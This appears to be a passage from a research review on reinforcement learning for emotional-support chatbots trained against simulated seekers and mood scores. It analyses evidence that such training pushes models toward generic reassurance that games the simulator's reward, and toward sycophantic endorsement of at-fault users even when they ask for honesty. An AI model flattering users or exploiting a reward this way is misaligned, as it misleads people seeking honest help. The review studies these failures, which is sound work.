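Zhang and colleagues tested the simulator on 100 conversation excerpts. Four people judged whether the character's mood should rise or fall. On average, they agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time and with each other 78.5% of the time. The judges had the same information as the simulator, including the hidden goal and the rules for the character's reactions. The test therefore shows that the simulator follows its script sensibly, but it doesn't show that real people would react the same way. It also covers only the direction of the mood change, while training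 depends on the size too.

Across ten models, average emotion scores correlated at 0.82 with ratings based on a questionnaire about helping relationships. DeepSeek-V3 produced those ratings from the characters' inner thoughts. It had also played the characters, so the same model wrote the thoughts, scored the mood and rated the relationship.

How highly a comforting reply scores depends partly on which language model simulates the user. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o, the average score of the tested models rose from 46.5 to 64.8. Manual checks showed that GPT-4o rewarded superficial lines such as "Everything will be fine!", whereas DeepSeek-V3 gave lower scores to generic comfort that didn't analyse the cause of the problem. The rankings of the tested models stayed similar, but that doesn't mean training would have similar results with either simulator. An agent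 learns from differences between the scores of its own replies, so it would learn little about improving on a platitude if the simulator already gave the platitude full marks.

RLVER uses DeepSeek-V3, the stricter of the two. Any shift towards generic comfort might therefore have been larger with GPT-4o as the seeker.

### What the simulated seekers want

Wang and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios for training and 100 for testing, with eight hidden goals.

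| Hidden goal | Training seekers | Test seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that they are not at fault | 66 | 11 |
| Help to reflect on their own part and grow | 66 | 13 |
| Critical analysis of the problem | 66 | 12 |
| Deep empathy rather than simple comfort | 64 | 13 |
| Someone who listens attentively | 63 | 12 |
| Analysis of why other people acted as they did | 60 | 11 |
| Advice that helps with the problem | 58 | 15 |
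| Sincere praise for something they did | 57 | 13 |

Half of the training seekers (250) want reflection, analysis or advice. Only 66 want the agent to agree that they did nothing wrong, and another 66 want help to examine themselves, which would often require the agent to challenge them. This mix seems balanced, and an agent that only comforted people would fail many of them. Wang and colleagues didn't test other mixes of goals, but Zhang, Xie and colleagues later varied the share of seekers who want agreement in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*.

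Other parts of the simulator reduce that balance. It instructs every character, including those who want advice, to have a heart-to-heart talk and satisfy its emotional needs by talking. The prompt for writing the background stories also says that the character should put its hidden goal ahead of seeking specific advice. That instruction makes sense for a character who wants praise, but it's odd for the 58 whose hidden goal is advice.

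Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the standard simulator may respond well to general encouragement even when a reply doesn't address the character's goal. An agent could then raise a character's score without providing the analysis that character wants. Since encouragement also suits characters who want praise or comfort, it would be a fairly safe choice for an agent that can't identify the hidden goal.

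### Training and test scores

Wang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model with no special training in emotional support. They trained it with PPO and with GRPO, using two prompts with each. One prompt required the model to write out its reasoning before every reply, and the other had it reply directly. In both, they told the model that it was good at making a friend feel better and should improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer.

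| Model | Average final emotion score | Conversations that reached 100 | Conversations that ended below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.3 | 2% | 76% |
| PPO, direct replies | 61.7 | 24% | 23% |
| PPO, written reasoning | 79.2 | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO, direct replies | 68.3 | 26% | 10% |
| GRPO, written reasoning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% |

The best model scored almost as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 82.4 on the same test. The test scenarios were new, but the simulator and the eight types of goal were the same as in training. The improvement could therefore come from better support, from learning which replies raise this simulator's mood score, or from both.

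The paper describes the reward in two ways. The main definition, $e_T/100$, uses only the final score, but another passage says that the current score serves as the reward at each intermediate turn. This difference could affect whether asking a question earns more reward than offering reassurance. In the example with four replies, a character who starts at 40 and receives only reassurance has scores of 46, 52, 58 and 64. If the agent asks the question first, the scores are 40, 49, 58 and 67. Asking the question leads to a higher final score, but reassurance alone gives a higher total across turns (220 against 214). The description of the experiments mentions only the final score, so the researchers probably used that.

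### Which strategies became more common

In the PPO run with written reasoning, the frequency of deep empathy rose from 0.8 to 6.53, and praise also rose sharply. Advice stayed below 1.1 in all four runs, and problem analysis remained infrequent.

The unit of these numbers is unclear. Wang and colleagues say they report the proportion of turns in which a strategy appears, but a proportion can't be 6.53. The numbers could be percentages or average counts per conversation. The appendix sets training conversations at eight turns, although the main text allows up to ten. The table shows what the numbers would mean over eight turns if each strategy counts at most once per turn.

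| Interpretation | Deep empathy at the start | Deep empathy at the end | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of turns | 0.8% | 6.5% | Under 1.1% |
| Count per eight-turn conversation | 10% of turns | 82% of turns | Under 14% of turns |

Counts per conversation seem more likely, because a model that showed deep empathy in only one of fifteen turns would hardly be called strongly empathetic, and the published sample conversation shows deep empathy far more often than that.

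If the numbers are counts, they depend partly on how long the conversations last. A character leaves when its score falls to about zero, and 76% of the base model's test conversations ended with a score below 10, so many of them were probably short. Suppose conversations averaged four turns at the start of training and eight at the end. Deep empathy would then have risen from 20% of turns to 82%, a fourfold increase, although the count rose eightfold. Similarly, if a model gave advice once per conversation throughout training, its curve would be flat even though its rate of advice per turn had halved.

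Despite these uncertainties, the increase in deep empathy is good evidence that training moved the model towards validation. The prompt, simulator and labelling method stayed the same within each run. Trained agents also tend to face calmer seekers, which would make validation less common, judging by Llama's behaviour in the Reddit audit. However, some of the increase may be paraphrase, which also counts as deep empathy here.

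The size of the increase depended on more than the reward. With PPO and direct replies, deep empathy ended at 2.1, less than a third of its frequency with written reasoning. However, only the prompt for direct replies asked the model to be brief. Restating someone's situation and naming an unspoken feeling take space, so the request for brevity may explain some of the gap.

The curves also suggest that training did more than select strategies that already worked. Wang and colleagues calculated each strategy's contribution, the average change in the emotion score after replies that used it. At the start, nearly every strategy had a negative contribution, including the empathetic ones. Training therefore had to improve how the model expressed empathy before empathetic replies could receive much reward. A planner that only picks strategy labels can't make that improvement. Deep empathy was also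 rare at first and became common, so poor exploration can't have prevented the model from learning it.

### Did the reward block shortcuts?

Wang and colleagues credit the reward for the low frequency of advice and problem analysis. They see these strategies as low-effort shortcuts that a consistent emotion score prevents the model from exploiting, but the evidence for this is weak.

Advice was already rare when training began, so the reward didn't have to suppress it. If the reward had blocked advice as a shortcut, there should be some sign of this, such as an early rise in advice followed by a fall. Consistent scoring wouldn't prevent exploitation either. If a simulator reliably gives extra points for praise, an agent can exploit that preference more easily than a random error.

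Advice is the goal of the conversation for 58 of the training seekers, and another 126 want an analysis of the problem or of other people's behaviour, so advice isn't necessarily a shortcut either. Encouragement is closer to a low-effort shortcut, because the agent can write it without understanding the problem.

However, the low average doesn't prove that the agent neglected people who wanted advice, because they make up only 11.6% of the training seekers. If the agent gave each of them advice four times and gave nobody else any, the average would be about 0.5 per conversation, still well below 1.1. Reporting how often the agent gave advice for each hidden goal would distinguish this case from an agent that rarely gives advice to anyone.

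The best evidence for the researchers' view is that advice became more effective in the PPO run with written reasoning. Its contribution rose from −4.0 to a positive value, which they take as a sign that the model learned when and how to give it. Better targeting alone could cause this rise, even if the advice itself didn't improve. For example, advice might raise the score by 5 for people who want it and lower it by 7 for everyone else. Its average contribution would then be −4 if a quarter of the advice went to people who want it, and +2 if three-quarters did.

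That would be a real improvement in support, but when a reply contains both empathy and advice, the measure counts the same change in mood toward both strategies. As the model became better at empathy, its advice could have seemed more effective because it came with kinder sentences. To separate the two effects, researchers could give the simulator the same reply with and without the advice.

### Missing labels and the solution–empathy axis

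The published curves show only part of the change in advice, because they count only advice specific to the seeker's situation. They leave out general tips such as "try to communicate more", relaxation exercises and recommendations to see a counsellor. A longer labelling prompt in the appendix, adapted from SAGE, has separate labels for all of these and for five kinds of question. The curves don't include those labels, so they can't show whether the model asked fewer questions. Neither the labels used for the curves nor those in the appendix have a category for challenging the seeker.

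The published count leaves out some kinds of advice, which could explain why the base model rarely gave advice by that count even though Wang and colleagues describe it as strongly solution-oriented. A small general-purpose model might well give many generic tips but few suggestions tailored to the person. If training then removed the generic tips, the agent would have moved away from problem-solving without any change in the advice curve.

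The evidence for such a move comes from a scale that runs from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy). The paper gives the base model's position as (−4.50, −3.33), with one coordinate for this scale and the other for a scale from structured to creative. It isn't certain which is which, but either number would put the model well on the solution side. After training with written reasoning, the model reached +4.08 with PPO and +3.92 with GRPO.

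A model's position on the scales depends heavily on the judgement of language models. In SAGE's original method, Gemini 2.5 Pro explains why selected conversations succeeded or failed and turns these explanations into a personality profile. It then uses the profile and the strategy percentages to place the evaluated model on both scales, so the positions aren't independent evidence for the strategy counts. Empathy and solutions are also opposite ends of one scale, so a model that improved at both could move towards only one of them.

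Wang and colleagues say the GRPO updates had no KL penalty. GRPO moved towards empathy faster than PPO at first, as expected with a weaker penalty, but finished slightly lower. The algorithms also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence of the penalty's effect.

### Can mood training improve suggestions?

A model can give better suggestions without giving more of them. Wang and colleagues had a language model rate conversations from 1 to 5 on five abilities, and all four trained models improved on every one. The PPO model with direct replies scored highest on Solution Crafting (3.77), compared with 3.53 for its GRPO counterpart. The PPO model with written reasoning scored highest on Empathic Depth (3.56) and Core Insight (3.44), the ability to identify the seeker's underlying needs.

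These results count against a simple trade-off between comfort and problem-solving, but the rating for solutions covers more than practical advice. A reply can earn 4 points by gently inviting someone to make tea or listen to a favourite song. The description of a 5-point reply includes going back to companionship when advice isn't needed. A warmer model could therefore get a higher rating even if its practical suggestions didn't improve.

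The model with the best suggestions also had the lowest emotion score of the four trained models (61.7). The simulator may have rewarded suggestions less than empathy, but the model's PPO run was also unstable, and its performance collapsed during training.

SAGE's tests of other models suggest another reason for a mood reward to favour praise. Most models did well at praise and affirmation, judged by the mood changes that followed, but struggled to provide effective solutions. Seekers might welcome better advice, but an agent trained on their mood could still learn to avoid giving advice because its own tends to disappoint them.

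A solution-oriented model could still score well. Zhang and colleagues classed o3 as solution-oriented, and it scored 62.7, close to the 62.9 of a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that they classed as empathy-oriented. The four highest-scoring models in their table were all empathy-oriented, but those models also differ in general ability.

RLVER includes two sample conversations with its trained models. In both, the seeker's boss has rejected an idea in a meeting, and the seeker's hidden goal is to receive praise and support. The PPO model that writes out its reasoning mostly restates the seeker's hurt and praises their courage. When the seeker asks what to do, it suggests talking to the boss privately or trying again at a later meeting. The PPO model that replies directly offers to help write up the idea and rehearse the pitch, and proposes getting something to eat together.

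Neither model's replies include a question about what the idea was, or address whether the boss's criticism that it lacked depth might be true. The direct-reply model's response calls the idea solid, although the seeker hasn't described it. Since this seeker wanted praise, such replies were a reasonable way to earn the reward. A conversation with one of the seekers who wanted critical analysis would be a harder test of whether training had made the models less likely to challenge seekers.

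### A less forgiving seeker

Wang and colleagues also built a harder version of the simulator, in which the character reveals less about its needs and its mood improves only when a reply addresses its hidden goal. When both simulators received the same excerpts and replies, the mood score rose after 52.4% of replies with the standard version and 33.1% with the harder one. A language model also rated how fully the characters expressed their thoughts and needs, giving the standard version 78.6% and the harder one 63.6%.

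The PPO results don't show that a stricter seeker teaches the model to give more useful advice, which we would expect if easy rewards for encouragement were the only reason for the shift towards comfort.

| Training simulator | Prompt | Score on the standard test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Direct replies | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Standard | Written reasoning | 79.2 | 59.6 |
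| Harder | Direct replies | 19.8 | 25.9 |
| Harder | Written reasoning | 66.4 | 44.7 |

Models trained with the harder simulator did worse even when tested on it. The model barely improved with direct replies. With written reasoning, it improved at empathy and insight, but its rating for Solution Crafting fell.

Wang and colleagues suggest that most of the agent's conversations never reached the point where practical suggestions were appropriate. This fits the argument about exploration, since an agent can't learn the value of good advice if the seeker leaves or never opens up enough for it to give any. Making the seeker more demanding therefore doesn't necessarily stop an agent from comforting too much, and may limit its practice to the early, comforting part of the conversation.

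The experiment changed two things at once, so it can't show whether the strictness or the secrecy caused the problem. A character that states its needs openly but accepts only a fitting reply would test strictness alone. The acceptance rates also combine all the strategies, so they don't show whether comfort lost much more of its value than advice did or both lost about the same amount.

### Rewarding where a conversation leads

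*Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs* (Yang, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced RLFF-ESC a month after RLVER appeared. The method rewards a reply for the conversation it is likely to lead to. The researchers sample several possible replies and simulate the rest of the conversation after each one. A critic model scores each simulated conversation as it develops, until the seeker's problem counts as solved or the conversation reaches a turn limit.

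The critic gives its first score only after the agent has written another reply and the seeker has answered it. A question therefore always has at least one follow-up before the critic judges it. If $c$ is the critic's final score and $T$ is the number of turns, counting the sampled reply, the reward is

$$r = \frac{c + 1/T}{2}.$$

This formula favours speed, but mainly near the start. With a perfect critic score of 1, the reward is 0.75 after two turns, 0.67 after three and 0.56 after eight. The third turn lowers the reward by about 0.08, while the eighth lowers it by less than 0.01. RLFF-ESC's penalty is therefore largest for the first extra turn, when the agent might want to ask about the problem, whereas PPDPP's was the same for every turn.

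The next step may weaken this pressure. Yang and colleagues label each reward 1 if it exceeds a cutoff and 0 otherwise, then train a classifier to predict the label from the conversation and the reply. With a cutoff of 0.6, a conversation with a perfect critic score would be labeled 1 after four turns but 0 after six. With a cutoff of 0.5, it would be labeled 1 after any number of turns, so extra questions would not lower the label as long as they led to a solution.

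The researchers then train the agent with GRPO, using the classifier's prediction as the main reward and adding a smaller one for writing out its reasoning in the required format. Unlike a planner limited to ESConv's labels, the agent could in principle learn to challenge the seeker. Yang and colleagues report that RLFF-ESC completed the goal more often and wrote better replies than earlier systems. These results support the value of planning ahead, but the higher completion rate could come from more questions, better suggestions or quicker reassurance.

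### When every reply sounds the same

Training on reward can also make replies repetitive. Wang and colleagues noticed that RLVER models without written reasoning tended to settle on safe lines such as "I'm here for you". In a count of strategies, each of these lines would qualify as support, even if the seeker had already read the same sentence several times.

*PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system meant to prevent this kind of repetition. The system compares each candidate reply with the conversation so far and with the other replies in its GRPO group, and reduces the reward for those that are too similar. Combined with a mood reward, this penalty could lower the total reward for repeated reassurance even if a simulated seeker kept responding well to it.

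PEER's own reward is based on the model's output, not the seeker's mood. Before replying, the model analyses the conversation, infers the seeker's emotion and selects a strategy. A reward model trained on human annotations gives 0.5 points for each of these steps it classifies as correct, and another 0.5 if the reply is at least as good as a reference reply. Completing the required format earns 1 point. The analysis includes deciding whether the conversation is at the exploration, comforting or action stage, so a suitable question can earn points before the seeker feels any better.

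The researchers report more empathetic replies and a better match between strategy and situation, with no loss of diversity. Because their reward differs so much from an emotion score, these results don't show how a mood reward changes the mix of strategies. They do suggest that rewarding the choice of a suitable strategy, as well as the seeker's mood, could keep an agent asking questions as it trains.

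A penalty for similar replies might not be enough by itself, because an agent could reword the same reassurance each time. SAGE has a measure that would detect this by comparing the sequence of strategies in each reply with the sequence in the next. DeepSeek-R1 varied its strategies a lot by this measure but scored only 53.7 for mood, so a mood reward may give an agent little reason to vary them.

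## Experiments that change the users or the reward

All four of RLVER's training runs used the same mix of seekers, so they don't show how training with seekers who wanted something else would have changed the model. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, by Zhang and colleagues, tests this by varying only the share of seekers who privately want validation. It keeps RLVER's base model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), 500 seeker profiles and emotion score.

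### Training with different mixes of seekers

The experiment has four arms, in which 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50% of the seekers want validation. The 24.6% arm uses RLVER's own mix of seekers. Zhang and colleagues describe the validation seekers as wanting to hear that they did nothing wrong, but only 66 of RLVER's 500 seekers (13.2%) have that hidden goal. Adding the 57 who want sincere praise gives 123 (24.6%), so the validation group probably includes both. Someone who wants praise may tolerate a gentle objection better than someone who wants to be told they are blameless.

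The researchers trained each arm with GRPO for 100 steps. At each step, the model held four conversations with each of 32 seekers, all played by a version of Qwen3.6. GRPO usually divides differences in reward by their spread within the group, which can make a trivial difference count as much as a large one. The researchers used a fixed scale instead, so that a given difference in reward counted equally in every arm. They trained the 0%, 24.6% and 50% arms with three random seeds each and the 12% arm with one, for a total of ten runs.

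The test used 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" in place of the simulated seekers. On this Reddit forum, people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was at fault. Voters had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The model wrote one reply to each post. In some versions of the test, the post ended with a request for reassurance or a request for honesty, such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly".

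Two language models from different families, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, labelled every reply without being shown which model had written it or whether the post had included a request. A reply counts as an endorsement if it says the poster is not in the wrong and names no fault of theirs. For the seeker who missed her sister's rehearsal, "You did nothing wrong" would be an endorsement, while the equally warm "I can see why you feel awful, but missing it probably hurt her" would not.

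The labels seem reliable. Two people labelled 150 of the replies, and the language models matched them on at least 96% of those where the two agreed. Of 52 replies that one annotator considered both warm and critical, each language model mislabelled only seven as endorsements.

### How much endorsement rose

The base model endorsed 34% of at-fault posters, according to Qwen3.6's labels. After training without validation-seekers, the rate was 34–36%. It rose by 3.1 points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the training mix (95% interval 2.0 to 4.1), or by 4.4 points according to Gemma-4's labels. According to the labels of a third, more lenient judge, the rate also rose among posters who asked for honesty, but by only 1.1 points.

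The average trend is clear, but individual runs vary a lot. The table shows how much more often four of the trained models endorsed at-fault posters who had asked for honesty, compared with the base model.

| Validation-seekers in training | Seed | Change, Qwen3.6's labels | Change, Gemma-4's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6% | 0 | +13.4 points | +16.6 points |
| 24.6% | 1 | +6.4 points | +7.4 points |
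| 50% | 0 | +10.6 points | +13.0 points |
| 50% | 1 | +20.9 points | +25.2 points |

By the end of training, one run with 24.6% validation-seekers endorsed more than a run with 50% did. A developer who trained only one model at each setting could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about the effect of the user mix.

The rise is also gradual, whereas the earlier worked example switched abruptly at 20%. Rewards for each reply vary across real conversations, so the share of validation-seekers needed for endorsement to earn the most reward should vary too. As the actual share grows, it would pass that threshold in more and more conversations. Training for only 100 steps would also smooth out a sharp switch.

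Across the six runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose almost as much when they asked for honesty (11.1 points) as when they made no request (12.7 points). Requests for honesty had barely affected the base model's responses, so they offered little protection for training to remove.

The rise was larger in a second base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at about 18 to 22 points after training with 50% validation-seekers. But one Llama run without validation-seekers also rose by 6 points, so the mix of users doesn't explain the whole effect in that model.

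### A lower threshold for everyone

A model that endorses more at-fault posters may have become worse at recognising fault, or it may recognise fault as well as before and need less persuading to take the poster's side. Zhang and colleagues separate these with signal-detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements. Let $H$ be the share of not-at-fault posters that the model endorses, $F$ the share of at-fault posters it endorses, and $z$ the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

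$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)].$$

The first number, $d'$, measures how differently the model treats the two groups. The second, $c$, measures how reluctant it is to endorse anyone.

The base model endorsed 61% of not-at-fault posters and 34% of at-fault ones, which gives a sensitivity $d'$ of about 0.69 and a threshold $c$ of about 0.07. If a change in threshold alone raised endorsement of at-fault posters to 47%, endorsement of not-at-fault posters should rise to about 73%. The runs with RLVER's own mix endorsed between 67% and 78% of not-at-fault posters. Raising the share of validation-seekers from 0% to 50% lowered $c$ by 0.46 by Qwen3.6's labels and 0.69 by Gemma-4's, while $d'$ didn't fall and may have risen slightly.

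So the trained model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who weren't. It also endorsed more of the posters who weren't at fault, as they arguably deserved. If the two groups were equal in size and correct treatment meant endorsing only those who weren't at fault, the share of posters treated correctly would stay at roughly 63%. The harm depends on how many real seekers are at fault and how much worse it is to reassure them wrongly than to withhold reassurance from someone blameless.

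### The user mix or the emotion reward?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase in endorsement to the mix of users rather than the emotion reward. Their best evidence is the arm with no validation-seekers, where endorsement didn't change even though the reward was the same emotion score. This suggests that an emotion reward doesn't by itself make this model side with people who are at fault.

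They also ruled out the possibility that any large change to the model would have the same effect. Models trained with more validation-seekers moved further from the base model, measured by KL divergence. But they also endorsed more than other models at the same distance, and distance alone had almost no effect. In the arm without validation-seekers, endorsement changed by no more than 3 points in either direction at any checkpoint.

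Finally, they replaced the emotion score with a language model's rating of each whole conversation from 1 to 10. The rating model didn't see the seeker's profile or emotion score, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. The table shows how much more often models endorsed at-fault posters who asked for honesty after training with 50% validation-seekers than after training with none.

| Reward | Difference, Qwen3.6's labels | Difference, Gemma-4's labels |
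|---|---|---|
| Emotion score | 17.4 points (15.3 to 19.6) | 20.8 points |
| Rating of the whole conversation | 13.1 points (11.2 to 15.0) | 18.4 points |

About three-quarters of the effect remained when measured with Qwen3.6's labels, and more remained with Gemma-4's. Models trained on the rating with no validation-seeking users again stayed close to the base model.

This shows that the effect can occur without a numerical report of mood, but it doesn't rule out mood rewards in general as the cause. The rating model's input included the seekers' replies, and its ratings correlated at 0.76 with the emotion scores. The model presumably rates a conversation higher when the seeker is delighted. Both rewards therefore reflected what the seekers liked, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Rating only the agent's side of the conversation would better test whether the mix matters when the reward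 ignores how seekers react.

The mix of users and the reward are better understood as parts of one cause. Users who seek validation can influence the model only if the reward responds to their approval, and such a reward favours endorsement only if enough of these users approve of it. The distinction still matters to developers because changing the mix of users is easier than designing a new reward.

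Endorsement may also have risen partly because fewer seekers rewarded candour. Increasing the share of validation-seekers from 24.6% to 50% cut the share of everyone else from 75.4% to 50%, including seekers who want reflection or critical analysis. An experiment could separate this effect from the effect of adding validation-seekers by replacing only seekers who want empathy or a listener and keeping the number who want analysis constant.

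The model's behavior during training also suggests poor exploration. Among seekers who wanted reflection or analysis, the share whom the model endorsed rose from 71% to 92%, although endorsement was the wrong reply for many of them. The model rarely challenged seekers in the four conversations it had with each, so it had little chance to learn that these people would have preferred a challenge. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding users who reward challenge, but they didn't test this or prompt the model to challenge seekers more often. They tried penalties for endorsement, but the results varied between seeds. One penalty reduced endorsement in one run and increased it in another.

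### When seekers say what they want

If hidden goals cause the general rise in endorsement, revealing them should stop it. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with RLVER's mix but stated each seeker's goal, either in the system prompt or in the seeker's first message. The model then learned to vary its endorsement with the stated goal. It endorsed at least 96% of posters whose stated goal was validation, whether or not they were at fault. When at-fault posters had a different stated goal, it endorsed them less often than the base model did, by 5 to 31 percentage points depending on the run, according to Qwen3.6's labels.

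An overall average could hide this almost completely. Suppose a model's endorsement rate for at-fault posters starts at 34%, then rises to 96% for those who seek validation and falls to 16% for the others. If 24.6% of posters seek validation, the average rises only to 36%.

Telling the model the users' goals didn't make it fairer. It sided with posters who asked for support, regardless of fault, and it still endorsed posters who asked for honesty in the test's own wording about 3.5 points more than the base model did. Most real users also don't state their goal, so the researchers present these runs as a way to diagnose the problem rather than fix it.

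### Endorsement without more validation

Counting validating replies would not have revealed the change. The Reddit posts come from ELEPHANT, a sycophancy benchmark with its own measure of validation. On that measure, the trained models ranged from 8.4 points below the base model to 1.8 points above it. The measure counts warm replies as validating even when they also name the poster's fault, so a model can replace "That sounds hard, but you owe her an apology" with "That sounds hard, and you owe her nothing" without changing its score. Scores on EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, didn't follow the share of validation-seekers either.

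Zhang and colleagues report endorsement but not the mix of strategies, so a change in strategy could also go unnoticed. The model in the arm without validation-seekers may have become much more empathetic or stopped giving advice while its endorsement stayed at 34%. A rise in endorsement doesn't show how much challenge disappeared either, because some of the new endorsements may have replaced replies that took no position. The test covers only single replies, so it can't show whether the model would have asked more questions before taking a side.

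Other teams' released models give some further support. Zhang and colleagues could compare six empathetic models with their base models. By both judges' labels, five of the six more often endorsed at-fault posters who had asked for honesty. For RLVER's GRPO model, the rise was 3.1 points by one judge's labels and 5.6 by the other's. For Kardia-R1, the rate rose from 30% to 64% by Qwen3.6's labels. But MINT-4B, one of two models for which the researchers had preregistered a prediction, didn't show a rise by Qwen3.6's labels. These models also differ from their base models in training data and algorithm, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward or the users.

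### Seekers who cooperate too easily

Simulated seekers can be unrepresentative in ways other than the hidden goal. Heo, Jin and Jo (2026) argue in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* that existing simulators produce seekers who are too cooperative, explaining themselves clearly and accepting advice readily. Real seekers often resist suggestions or reveal little.

To build a more varied simulator, the researchers collected 11,066 support conversations from Reddit and described each seeker by nine features, including resistance, engagement, willingness to disclose and message length. They then trained a small Llama model to play seekers with a given combination of features. Three graduate students in clinical psychology compared it with three existing simulators and judged its seekers more psychologically plausible in 62% to 71% of comparisons. However, the simulator isn't fully controllable.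 When the researchers labelled its conversations and compared the labels with the requested features, the average macro-F1 was 0.55, and psychological features such as resistance were harder to reproduce than message length.

Heo and colleagues had seven supporter models talk to these seekers and to those of ESC-Judge, a simulator that prompts GPT-4o. Two graduate students and a language model rated a sample of 60 conversations on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows how much lower the average ratings were with the more varied seekers.

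| Skill | Change, human ratings | Change, model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting | −0.90 | −0.83 |
| Identifying the problem | −1.17 | −0.73 |
| Suggestions | −1.58 | −1.07 |
| Informativeness | −1.92 | −1.47 |
| Sharing experiences | −0.42 | −1.07 |

In both sets, ratings fell more for suggestions and information than for comfort. Easy seekers therefore seem to overrate both comfort and advice, but advice more, which complicates the usual worry that they teach an agent to offer superficial reassurance. If an emotion score followed the same pattern, training on more realistic seekers could push an agent further towards comfort.

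The earlier KL formula shows how large the difference could be. Suppose an agent initially uses validation and suggestions equally often, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If validation raises cooperative seekers' mood by 0.6 and a suggestion raises it by 0.5, training would lead to 73% validation. If the gains fall to 0.5 and 0.3 with resistant seekers, training would lead to 88% validation, because the gap between the gains has doubled.

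This remains an inference, because Heo and colleagues didn't train an agent, and a rating of how good a suggestion is can differ from its effect on a seeker's mood. Training with written reasoning on RLVER's harder simulator lowered the ratings for solutions, which gives the inference a little support. A direct test would train one agent on low-resistance seekers and another on high-resistance seekers, with the same reward for both.

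The conversations that went badly also show that asking more questions isn't always better. With resistant seekers, the supporter models kept apologising instead of offering anything useful. With seekers who said little, the models kept asking the same kind of question when they could have validated or reflected feelings. A reward that reduced questioning in those conversations might improve the support.

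### Rewarding values instead of mood

The other way to isolate a cause is to keep the same seekers and change what the reward measures. Kim and colleagues come close to this by training two versions of ES-VR, one that rewards a supporter when seekers express positive values and one that rewards better mood.

Both versions start with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and imitate conversations that GPT-4o-mini generated. At each turn, the supporter can draw on a reference reply from a second model, which the researchers trained on support threads from Reddit. To create training pairs, they generate one reply that uses the reference and one that doesn't, then simulate what follows each. A reply at turn $t$ receives

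$$R_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} x_{t+k},$$

where $x$ is either the number of target values in the seeker's message or a mood score. The mood score comes from ten judgements by a critic model, on the same scale from "worse" to "solved" that PPDPP uses. DPO then trains the supporter to prefer the reply with the higher total. The sum covers the seeker's next three messages without discounting, so it can credit an early question.

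GPT-4o-mini rated the resulting conversations from 1 to 5 and estimated the seeker's remaining distress on a similar scale.

| Version | Suggestions | Comforting | Identifying the problem | Sharing experiences | Remaining distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood, before DPO | 4.51 | 4.91 | 4.83 | 3.64 | 1.97 |
| Mood, after DPO | 4.74 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 4.05 | 1.86 |
| Values, before DPO | 4.72 | 4.90 | 4.85 | 3.76 | 1.86 |
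| Values, after DPO | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.90 | 3.85 | 1.75 |

With the mood reward, the rating for suggestions rose by 0.23. The rating for comfort barely moved, but it was already close to 5 and had little room to rise. The largest gain was in sharing experiences, which suggests that replies with some self-disclosure earned a higher mood reward.

The value version seems better at almost everything, including relief, but it differs from the mood version in more than its reward. It has an extra component that chooses which values to encourage, and its reference model received a second stage of training. The best value model also learned from conversations held by its own fine-tuned version, whereas the mood model learned from GPT-4o-mini's. When Kim and colleagues trained value models on GPT-4o-mini's conversations too, the advantage in relief disappeared. Remaining distress ranged from 1.83 to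 1.94 across eight settings, compared with 1.82 and 1.86 for the two mood models. The estimates are also rough, since they correlate at only 0.345 with real seekers' ratings in ESConv.

In head-to-head comparisons, the mood model encouraged values about as well as the value model. Its win rate was 49% when GPT-4o-mini judged the seeker's experience and 51% when it judged the supporter's contribution. This may be because many of the same replies score highly under both rewards.

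Kim and colleagues report each strategy's share of the data that the value version imitated, before the reward influenced it. The alternative replies use the reference where GPT-4o-mini initially decided not to, and vice versa.

| Group | Initial replies | Alternative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 47.3% | 8.9% |
| Problem-solving | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Questioning | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Borderline | 13.1% | 52.4% |

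Self-disclosures alone make up nearly half of the alternative replies. GPT-4o-mini avoided the reference about 90% of the time at first, so a typical pair contrasts an affirming reply with a personal story. DPO can change the balance between these, but few pairs show whether a question would have worked better than either.

The near-absence of questions therefore comes from the model that generated the data rather than from a reward for mood or values. The lack of questions may also have limited the result. The researchers analysed 40 of the value model's lowest-scoring conversations and found that 23 needed deeper exploration of the seeker's problems. Two clinical psychologists also wanted the model to understand seekers' circumstances more deeply, though they praised it for validating people's difficulties without dwelling on them, which GPT-4o tended to do.

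The main results compare outcomes and skills, not how often the trained models used each strategy. A model trained with a mood reward can make better-rated suggestions, but these results don't show whether it makes more of them.

### Rewarding accuracy and variety

Zhou and colleagues use a reward with no mood term, which shows how much reinforcement learning can change the mix of strategies for other reasons. They designed the reward to reduce preference bias, the overuse of some strategies. They first train a model to imitate ESConv's supporters, then sample ten replies to the same conversation. The accuracy part of the reward, $c$, is the proportion of those replies that use the strategy the human supporter chose.

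The other part depends on entropy, a measure of how widely the ten replies spread across strategies. If $p(s)$ is the share that uses strategy $s$, the entropy is

$$e = -\sum_s p(s)\log p(s),$$

and dividing by $\log 8$ puts it between 0 and 1. If at least one reply matches the human choice, the model earns $1 - e/\log 8$, which favours consistency. If none matches, it earns $e/\log 8$, which favours trying something else.

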